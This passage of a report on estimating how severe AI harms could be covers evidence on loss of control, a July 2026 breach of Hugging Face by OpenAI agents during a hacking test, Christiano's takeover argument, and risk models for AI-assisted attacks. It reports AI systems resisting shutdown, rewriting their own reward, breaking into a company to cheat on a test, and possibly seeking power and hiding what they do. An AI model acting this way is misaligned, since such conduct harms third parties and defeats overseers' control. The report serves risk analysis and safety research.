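| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that gave good results in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
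| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the score used for training | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in pursuit of a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The studies of self-preservation show why the ratings were low. In one, researchers put 16 models in a crisis where they faced being shut down, and many of the models acted to prevent it. But the researchers had designed the crisis so that a model could protect its goal only by acting harmfully, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. The results of a study of reward hacking are harder to dismiss. After training on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring, models rewrote their own reward in fewer than 1 per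 cent of trials, though nobody had trained them to do so. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this phrase describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Weak evidence doesn't imply that a loss of control is unlikely or that it would be minor.

The judgements also depend on how strictly the raters apply the scale. With stricter ratings, six of the eight properties would be speculative, and only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. With more generous ratings, all eight would be at least weakly plausible, and agency and strategic deception would be highly plausible. Situational awareness is the only property for which the direction changes. The review covers models available up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues used somewhat later evidence and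 found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

The scoring rules also have a weakness. A study needs only two "reasonable" ratings out of three to reach the "highly" level, so it can reach that level without one for external validity, which no study received. The only result that did so, against situational awareness, came from a test whose relevance outside the laboratory was in doubt.

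For the most dangerous abilities, it may be impossible to show that test results hold in the real world, because no responsible researcher would release a system onto the internet to see whether anyone could stop it. Uuk and colleagues therefore call their assessment a baseline for monitoring, "not a risk ceiling". They also judge each property separately, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine. Without such a model, the assessment cannot support an upper limit on the probability of a loss of control, and it does not try to estimate the damage.

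### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provided some of the realism that the experiments lacked. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability, and they were looking for information that would let them cheat on it. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it had not released, with its public model GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. It says the agents' actions were unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

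ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* quotes Hugging Face as saying it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

This case, too, counts as a loss of control under some definitions but not others. It fits the European definition, at least on a literal reading. It probably does not fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because people were able to end the episode. The known damage also looks far below $1.4 billion, so on Apollo Research's scale the breach would be a Deviation rather than a loss of control, though Stix and colleagues say that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

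The breach shows that AI agents can attack a real company without being told to, so such behaviour can no longer all be dismissed as an effect of artificial experiments. It is weaker evidence about ordinary products, because OpenAI had asked the agents to find advanced ways to attack computer systems and had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

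As evidence about severity, the breach gives a lower limit: the worst case is at least this bad. It gives almost no upper limit. Suppose that incidents are independent and that their sizes all come from the same distribution, whatever its shape. The chance that the next incident will be larger than all of the first $n$ is

$$P(\text{new record}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

After one incident, the chance that the next will be the largest yet is one in two, and after nine it is still one in ten. The formula doesn't show how much larger the new record would be. It probably understates the risk from AI, because more capable systems could do more damage than those that caused the earlier incidents.

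The breach is also weak evidence about persistence. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, so they had little reason to hide or to stay in Hugging Face's systems after getting them. Defenders stopped these agents, but this does not show that they could remove a system that was trying to stay. OpenAI also found that its agents had begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage on an internal system in early July, but neither of these earlier signs led it to prevent the breach.

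### Paul Christiano's warning

That September, several researchers gave much starker warnings than "weakly plausible". Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build systems they could not fully control.

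The most detailed argument came from Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He reasons as follows:

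1. AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Better systems would then build still better ones, and the result could be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
2. Developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as possible. This could lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done.
3. If developers build superintelligence without better ways of aligning it with human aims, people will permanently lose control of it, and most of them could die.

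Christiano calls the evidence for such a rapid acceleration very uncertain, and thinks that full automation of research could take anything from several months to several years. The Hugging Face breach supports part of the second step, since the agents broke into a company to do well on a test, but it does not show that they would seek lasting power. Uuk and colleagues cite a warning that researchers may be repeating a mistake from 1970s studies of language in apes, by reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation. The severity and persistence of a loss of control depend entirely on the third step, which has the least direct evidence because it concerns systems that nobody has yet built.

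In a footnote, Christiano puts the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. These figures imply an average risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely. Two months later, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quoted him as saying that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He had said in September that his numbers expressed a subjective belief and did not come from a model that gives stable estimates. The change within two months supports this, and neither figure can serve as a limit.

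His warning and the evidence review conflict less than they appear to, because Uuk and colleagues graded experiments on models from mid-2025 or earlier, while Christiano was making a forecast about much more capable systems. Uuk and colleagues also say that weak findings in existing systems do not refute the theoretical case for loss of control. The main disagreement is over how much anyone can infer from the behaviour of today's agents, and the breach is the best example. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures in November, summarised the view of the breach in those lectures. He said that the agents had followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but had not treated humans as obstacles or aimed to take over completely. A sceptic could reply that those two missing elements are what needs explaining.

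In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived. Such an outcome would be as lasting as possible, while its death toll could be anywhere from zero to all of humanity. It is also a form of disempowerment, which Apollo Research left out of its taxonomy.

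## How the size of AI-assisted attacks is estimated

Attacks by people using AI can be easier to bound than an AI takeover, because physical or economic limits constrain some of them.

### Physical and economic limits

A release of a poisonous chemical cannot seriously harm more people than it reaches, or more than the number of harmful doses it contains. An analyst who knows how much an attacker could obtain and how many people could be nearby can therefore calculate an upper limit on casualties. AI might help the attacker obtain more, which would raise the limit, but the harm would still stop growing once the chemical had dispersed.

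The limit on a cyberattack's damage depends on how many organisations share the vulnerable software and how long they take to recover. Suppose 40,000 dental practices use the same booking program, each loses $5,000 a day while shut, and all can reopen within ten days. An attack through that program can cost them at most $2 billion in lost business. This limit is less firm than the chemical one. If all the practices need help from the same few engineers, recovery might take 30 days, and the limit would rise to $6 billion.

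A contagious disease is harder to cap because each case can cause more. If an infected person infects $R$ others on average, one case leads to $R$ cases in the next round, $R^2$ in the round after that, and so on. When $R$ is below 1, the expected total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

An outbreak that starts with one case leads to an average of two cases in total if $R$, the average number of people each case infects, is 0.5, and ten if it is 0.9. If $R$ stays at 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. A large outbreak then ends only when it runs short of people to infect, or when isolation, vaccines and changes in behaviour push $R$ below 1. The size of the original release matters little, because with $R$ at 2, halving the number of people first infected delays the epidemic by only one round of infection. Any useful upper limit therefore has to assume something about how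 well governments and the public will respond, which is much harder to guarantee than the quantity of chemical in a chemical attack.

Self-replicating malware poses the same problem. Chin distinguishes harms that follow a linear path from those that involve feedback loops and cascading failures, and classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as linear. This classification makes sense for the route from an AI model to an attack, because that route is direct, but it is misleading about the size of an epidemic.

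### Fault trees and event trees

Where physical limits are too loose to be useful, analysts try to estimate how likely different amounts of harm are. Their main method, probabilistic risk assessment, comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

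A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backwards to its possible causes. If cooling fails only when both the main pump and the backup pump fail, and the two failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 give a combined chance of 1 in 5,000. If either failure were enough, the chance would be almost 3 per cent. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence.

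Regulators can use such numbers to set firm limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

The method assumes that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a poor assumption for AI. An engineer can diagram a power grid, look up the failure rate of each part and combine the rates. A modern AI system does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

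The size of deliberate attacks is somewhat easier to estimate in advance than that of other AI risks. Criminals who use AI usually still have to get into a network, find something valuable and turn it into money, and investigators have studied those steps for decades. This is one reason the most detailed estimates so far concern cyberattacks.

### The six-step method

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines risk modelling as building detailed scenarios and estimating the likelihood and severity of each step in them. Murray and colleagues, who work at the organisation SaferAI, turn this into a procedure:

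1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, most of which they discard as implausible, uncommon or less relevant to AI.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps that must succeed and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who do not use AI, as a baseline.
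4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, that bear on each number.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given level of difficulty.
6. Fit a probability distribution to each answer and combine them in a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for every number, calculates the loss and repeats this many times.

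Dividing an attack into finer steps makes each step easier to estimate, but a detailed list of steps also leaves out other routes to the same result, which an expert asked a broader question might have considered. To test their baseline review, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a security expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

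Estimates of how benchmark scores relate to attacks depend almost entirely on expert judgement, because no data connect a test score to the success of real criminals. For each level of difficulty, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss and revise their answers.

For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as damage they use a relative of it, the PERT distribution, which has a minimum $a$, a most likely value $m$ and a maximum $b$. Its mean is

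$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If the damage from an attack is most likely to be $200,000 but could range from $100,000 to $900,000, the mean is $300,000. The simulation will never produce an attack that costs more than $900,000, but that limit comes from the analyst's choice of curve and is not evidence that larger losses are impossible.

### An invented example

If gangs lock hotels out of their booking systems and demand payment, the expected annual loss is the number of gangs, times the attempts each gang makes per year, times the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success.

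| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 40% | 2 times |
| Chance of then reaching the booking system | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times |
| Chance of then locking it | 50% | 50% | None |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 5% | 12% | 2.4 times |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 times |
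| Expected loss per year | $5 million | $43.2 million | 8.6 times |

AI adds 20 per cent to the damage per attack and at most doubles any other input, but the expected loss rises almost ninefold because the inputs are multiplied together. An evaluator who tested only whether AI helped gangs to break in would miss most of the increase.

#### Steps that succeed together

The 5 per cent in the first column assumes that the three steps are independent, but a hotel that is easy to get into probably has weak defences throughout. Suppose that half the hotels are badly defended, with chances of 30, 80 and 80 per cent for the three steps, and the other half are well defended, with chances of 10, 20 and 20 per cent. The averages are still 20, 50 and 50 per cent, but attacks now succeed 19.2 per cent of the time against the first group and 0.4 per cent against the second, or 9.8 per cent overall. The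 expected loss without AI is then $9.8 million, almost twice the original estimate.

Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the hotel example, the correct answers would be 20, 65 and about 75 per cent, which multiply to 9.8 per cent. The experts have to remember that the hotels still under attack after the first step are mostly the badly defended ones.

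Uncertainty about AI itself creates another kind of dependence among the factors. Suppose an analyst thinks AI is equally likely to double each of the four main factors (gangs, attempts, success and damage) or leave it unchanged. If the four are independent, losses have a 1 in 16 chance of growing 16-fold, and they grow about fivefold on average. If one capable system would double all four or none, losses have a 1 in 2 chance of growing 16-fold, and they grow 8.5-fold on average.

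The factors that determine an attack's size probably depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues observe that AI capabilities tend to improve together, but that most current risk models assume independence. An analyst would need to estimate ten pairwise relationships for five factors, and 45 for ten factors. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) treats the choice of dependence as a basic part of any Monte Carlo simulation because it affects every draw.

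Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together and preserves some of the dependence between the values. They do not model the link between success and the number of attackers, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people.

### The results for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by states. Its most detailed scenario is ransomware against small businesses, in which criminals copy a firm's data, lock its computers and demand payment. In the baseline, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4 per cent chance of success, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, which comes to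 $102 million a year across all the groups.

The paper checks this against known ransom payments. The ten groups contain about 100 of the roughly 3,000 people thought to be in the business. If all 3,000 earned as much per person as these 100 do, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. But ransoms make up only about a fifth of the modelled damage. The rest is the cost of recovery, which this check does not cover.

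| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely annual loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems in October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that can solve every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two rows, but the uncertainty within each row is far larger. For the 2025 systems, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The $102 million baseline is not directly comparable with the most likely values, because it was calculated by multiplying best guesses without a simulation. Multiplying the most likely value of each factor generally does not give the most likely value of the result.

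The percentiles describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. Even if the average were certain to be below $2.9 billion, losses in a single year could be higher.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimators thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Some of the fall looks like an artefact, because the estimators gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average.

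An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates in the table by playing five types of security expert. For the small-business scenario, nine of the 43 human experts invited also gave estimates. The AI's estimates of the step probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in the total loss, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The table may therefore understate the risk as human experts see it, and the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

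### Networks and bands

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by some of the researchers who ran the workshop on risk models, proposes estimating the probability of crossing a danger threshold instead of estimating an annual loss. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Murray and colleagues also use such networks, but mainly to combine the steps of one attack. The newer proposal covers the wider situation, including how well defenders respond.

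The advantage of a network is that new evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. For example, suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI can write phishing emails as well as an expert. They put the chance of a surge in phishing at 80 per cent if it can and 20 per cent if it cannot, so the overall chance of a surge is 38 per cent. If a surge happens, the probability that AI can write phishing emails as well as an expert rises to about 63 per cent (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.38).

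The paper collects evidence that could go into a real network. In one trial, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on links in phishing emails that an automated system had researched and sent. The rate was about the same for emails by human experts and 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020, but the count does not show how much of the increase AI caused. The paper describes how to build the network but does not calculate the probability of crossing its sample threshold. That threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", so someone would still have to decide how large a shift counts.

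Bayesian networks become unwieldy as they grow. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no facts needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues add that standard networks cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

Wisakanto and colleagues give up precise probabilities altogether. They argue that for new or very rare events, an assessor should choose a broad band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind it. As Murray and colleagues describe the framework, it has ten levels of risk and breaks likelihood down as follows:

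$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Ranges show uncertainty better than single numbers, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If an assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the lowest and highest estimates of the overall probability differ by a factor of 1,000. Such a range may be enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one, but a regulator could not use it to enforce a limit that falls inside it.

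### Estimates for epidemics

Biological attacks are too rare to supply loss figures like those for ransomware. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years is still useful evidence, because it sets an upper bound on their rate. If attacks of some kind happen at a constant rate $r$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-rT}$, which falls below 5 per cent when $r$ is more than about $3/T$. Thirty years without an attack would therefore be good evidence against a rate above one per decade, but not against a rate of one per 50 years. The bound applies only to how often attacks occurred, not to how large one could be, and it would no longer hold if AI made attacks easier.

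Researchers can make conditional estimates. For example, Halstead and Righetti, cited by Murray and colleagues, estimate how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI added ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza.

To get an overall probability, an analyst must also estimate how likely the condition is. In an invented example, the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.5 per cent if AI reaches the stated level and 0.1 per cent if it does not. An analyst who thinks AI has a 40 per cent chance of reaching that level should put the overall risk at 0.26 per cent. Another analyst might accept both conditional figures but think the condition almost certain, and arrive at nearly 0.5 per cent. The conditional form shows that they disagree about the progress of AI, not about terrorism.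 Neither figure limits the number of deaths, which would depend on how the disease spread and how people responded.

### How far anyone can check the numbers

The baselines are weak even for ordinary cybercrime. Attackers rarely disclose their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Among the sources for the ransomware estimate, the average payment ranges from $106,000 in a survey of smaller firms to $3.9 million in a survey of firms of all sizes. The sources cover different victims and periods, so an analyst has to decide which figure best fits small businesses.

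Once a system can solve every task in a benchmark, the benchmark is "saturated" and can't measure further improvement. This limits the ransomware estimate, which relies on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. In October 2025 the best results were about 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. A system that barely solves the hardest task would get the same risk estimate as one that solves them all easily. The second row of the ransomware table is therefore not an upper limit on the risk from more capable systems, and AI has become much better at hacking since those simulations.

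A high score also does not show that anyone will use the ability it measures, or that this ability is the one that matters. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, yet the model uses Cybench to estimate ransom sizes because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption. The paper acknowledges that Cybench is a poor fit for this purpose.

The model also assumes that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Both assumptions tend to make the estimate too high. However, the model handles rare, enormous losses badly, which tends to make the estimate too low. Nobody has measured these errors, so the estimate is not a reliable upper or lower limit even for the one scenario it describes.

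Jackson and colleagues suggest two partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the answer most, and they can test individual steps with trials that compare novices with and without AI. Murray and colleagues propose comparing predictions with later losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something in the model is wrong. Using AI systems as estimators would make the work much cheaper, but it would be circular, because the systems would be helping to judge how dangerous similar systems are.

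Some decisions depend less on accurate estimates. If several models give different estimates of the total damage, but in all of them better backups would prevent more of it than staff training would, a company can reasonably spend its money on backups.

### From one scenario to the total

Even a perfect estimate for small-business ransomware would leave out every other kind of attack. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past. They defend this by arguing that wholly new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be right for a single year, but they are judging the size of a risk they have not modelled, and the argument becomes weaker over longer periods.

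Adding up the nine cyber scenarios would not produce a reliable total either. One scenario covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and its damage includes ransomware attacks by the buyers. The ransomware scenarios could include some of the same losses, so the sum might count them twice while leaving out other attacks entirely. If the estimate for the costliest scenario is sound, the total must be at least that large. Setting an upper limit on the total would also require a limit on the losses from all attacks that nobody has modelled.

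## The argument that the harms cannot be listed in advance

Some researchers argue that analysts could never model enough kinds of attack and accident to close this gap, either because general-purpose AI can do too many different things or because people cannot predict an agent more capable than themselves.

### The event-space argument

An event space is the full set of outcomes to which an analyst wants to assign probabilities. For a die, it has six members. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can write down the event space for frontier AI. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

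1. To assign probabilities, an analyst needs a defined set of outcomes.
2. Nobody can describe all the outcomes of general-purpose AI systems that work in open environments.
3. Therefore nobody can give a complete loss distribution, which would assign a probability to every level of loss.

The need for a defined set comes from the standard mathematics of probability. If no two of the outcomes $A_1, A_2, \dots$ can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their separate chances:

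$$P(A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots) = P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots$$

This rule fails if the outcomes overlap, as they do in many lists of AI risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of such risks, has many overlapping entries. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a major cyberattack at 5 per cent, the chance of a long blackout at 4 per cent and the chance of both at 3 per cent. The chance of at least one is 6 per cent, but adding the two entries gives 9 per cent.

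Carpenter and colleagues support their claim that the list of harms can never be complete by quoting a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues on testing AI models for extreme risks. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that developers cannot fully foresee how a model will behave after release, since users find new applications and new ways of prompting it. They also wrote that it is difficult to anticipate every route to extreme harm, especially when a capable model may find creative ways to reach its goals. Carpenter and colleagues think "impossible" would be more accurate than "difficult".

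In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) reach a similar view using a method from disaster planning. Planners divide the risk from an earthquake into the hazard (the earthquake itself), the exposure (the people and buildings in the area) and the vulnerability (how easily the earthquake could harm them). All three are hard to estimate for general-purpose AI because people can use the same system for so many purposes. Zanotti and colleagues think an estimate may be feasible for AI that follows explicit rules in a controlled environment.

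One of their examples shows that a harm can be easy to list even when its probability is unknown. Anyone can foresee criminals tricking a code-writing model into producing malicious software, but analysts have no way to say how probable this is before the model is released.

Harms from AI may also be harder to list than those from natural hazards. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an AI system with harmful aims might prefer actions that people have not imagined, because nobody would be watching for them. Publishing a list of feared disasters could then make the unlisted ones more likely, whereas an earthquake is no more likely in a town that has not prepared for it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for analysts to share what they know.

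Even so, an incomplete list does not by itself rule out a sound estimate. Insurers cannot list every way a house might burn down, but they can still sell fire cover at sensible prices because many houses burn every year, and the records include fires with causes nobody had foreseen. Analysts have no such record for AI catastrophes, so the list matters much more.

### Grouping outcomes by their result

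A fire insurer mostly needs to know how often houses burn and what the damage costs. An analyst can treat AI in the same way by sorting outcomes according to their result. For example, every future year will fall into exactly one of these groups:

- AI causes no deaths.
- AI causes 1 to 50 deaths.
- AI causes 51 to 1 million deaths.
- AI causes more than 1 million deaths.

The groups do not overlap, and together they cover everything that could happen, including disasters nobody has imagined. A fault tree likewise starts from a result, such as damage to a reactor's core. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that analysts must combine similar routes to harm into categories.

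A loss distribution can be defined without a list of causes, which answers the argument as stated. If $L$ is the number of deaths that AI causes in a year, then $P(L > d)$ is meaningful for any number $d$, and its values for every $d$ make up the complete distribution. Harms other than deaths need a separate scale.

However, defining a probability provides no evidence about its value. For a reactor, that evidence comes from the failure rates of its parts, but for AI it would have to come from the list of causes, which nobody can complete. Counting past events doesn't help with the last group because it contains none, and analysts disagree about whether any other kind of event could be used instead.

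The listed causes therefore still give only a lower limit on the total risk, as in the cyberattack models. An analyst who estimated the risk from listed causes at 2 per cent and from unlisted causes at no more than 1 per cent could cap the total at 3 per cent, but would need some reason for choosing 1 per cent over 10. Carpenter and colleagues divide the total risk into events that people have observed, events they have only imagined and events they have not imagined. They estimate the first two and do not try to estimate the third.

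#### Probability as a degree of belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected the idea that probability has to start from a complete list. He defined a probability as a person's degree of belief, shown by the bets they would accept. His main requirement was coherence, meaning that no combination of those bets would make the person certain to lose money. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that de Finetti did not accept the standard formulation they rely on.

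On this view, a forecaster can give probabilities for a few events and say nothing about the rest. Coherence then limits the probabilities the forecaster can give to related events. Someone who gives a 3 per cent chance to an AI-driven cyber disaster and a 2 per cent chance to an AI-assisted epidemic must put the chance of at least one between 3 and 5 per cent. But the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind could be anywhere from 3 to 100 per cent, because the forecaster has said nothing about other causes.

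De Finetti's approach therefore removes the need for a list but doesn't supply the missing upper limit. Coherence also doesn't make a belief accurate, since one forecaster could coherently put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 and another at one in two.

### The Lucretius problem

When people cannot list what might happen, they often treat the worst event so far as the worst possible. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one.

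Suppose a town has measured its river for 50 years and builds a wall exactly as high as the worst flood on record. If the climate and the river stay the same, the highest flood of the whole century is as likely to come in the second 50 years as in the first. The wall therefore has a one in two chance of being too low at some point in the next 50 years. In general, the chance that a record from $n$ years will fall within the next $m$ years is

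$$P(\text{new record within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

This calculation, like the one for AI incidents after the Hugging Face breach, assumes that events are independent and that their distribution doesn't change. Carpenter and colleagues warn that the distribution of harm from AI may change. The worst losses could become larger over time, or losses just short of the worst could become more common. A regulator that required AI companies to insure only against a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would make the same mistake as the town, based on a much shorter record.

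### Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

The other argument for unpredictability concerns the AI system's intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that machines more intelligent than people would change the world so quickly that existing ways of thinking about the future would stop working. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said that authors who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if such machines arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

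Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the idea into a short proof by contradiction. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

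The argument is weak where it infers that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as intelligent as the system. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, a beginner can predict its next move perfectly by running a second copy, but this doesn't make the beginner a strong player. AI developers use a similar method when they test a model before releasing it, though the tests can only approximate the situations that will arise after release.

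Yampolskiy rules out only the precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. He accepts that people can still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. Setting a limit on harm does not require predicting specific actions. A prison governor does not need to know which prisoners will try to jump over a ten-metre wall to be confident that none will succeed.

#### The chess reply

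In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of predicting a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will probably win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be confident of arriving without knowing any of the turns in advance.

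Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this as a general feature of thinking about very intelligent programs. People become less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome of those actions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Yampolskiy quotes, also doubted that superintelligence would make the future wholly unpredictable. He suggested that if several such systems competed, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic theory.

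These replies show that greater intelligence does not make everything unpredictable, but they help much less with bounding harm. Yudkowsky can predict the result because he knows Kasparov's goal and believes he can achieve it. Chess also limits the harm Kasparov can do by playing, since the worst outcome for his opponent is losing the game. An AI system working on the internet has no comparable limit, and its developers may not know what goal it has learned.

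Knowing a system's goal may not help much in predicting the side effects of pursuing it. The visitor can predict that they will reach the airport, but not whether the driver will hit a cyclist on the way. OpenAI knew it had given its agents a hacking test to solve, but did not foresee that they would break into Hugging Face for help with the answers. Yampolskiy argues that most routes to a desirable result are unsafe, usually because of their side effects. The chess reply is even less reassuring if a very capable system has a harmful goal, because it implies that the system will succeed.

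### Containment and the halting problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make a more technical argument that no procedure can inspect a superintelligent program, block it if it would harm people and otherwise let it run.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a program that used the procedure to predict whether it would stop and then did the opposite, which is a contradiction.

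Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, called Harm, that can tell whether any program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then, if $T$ ever stops, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if $T$ stops.
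4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Checking that it was harmless would then require solving the general problem.

#### Particular programs

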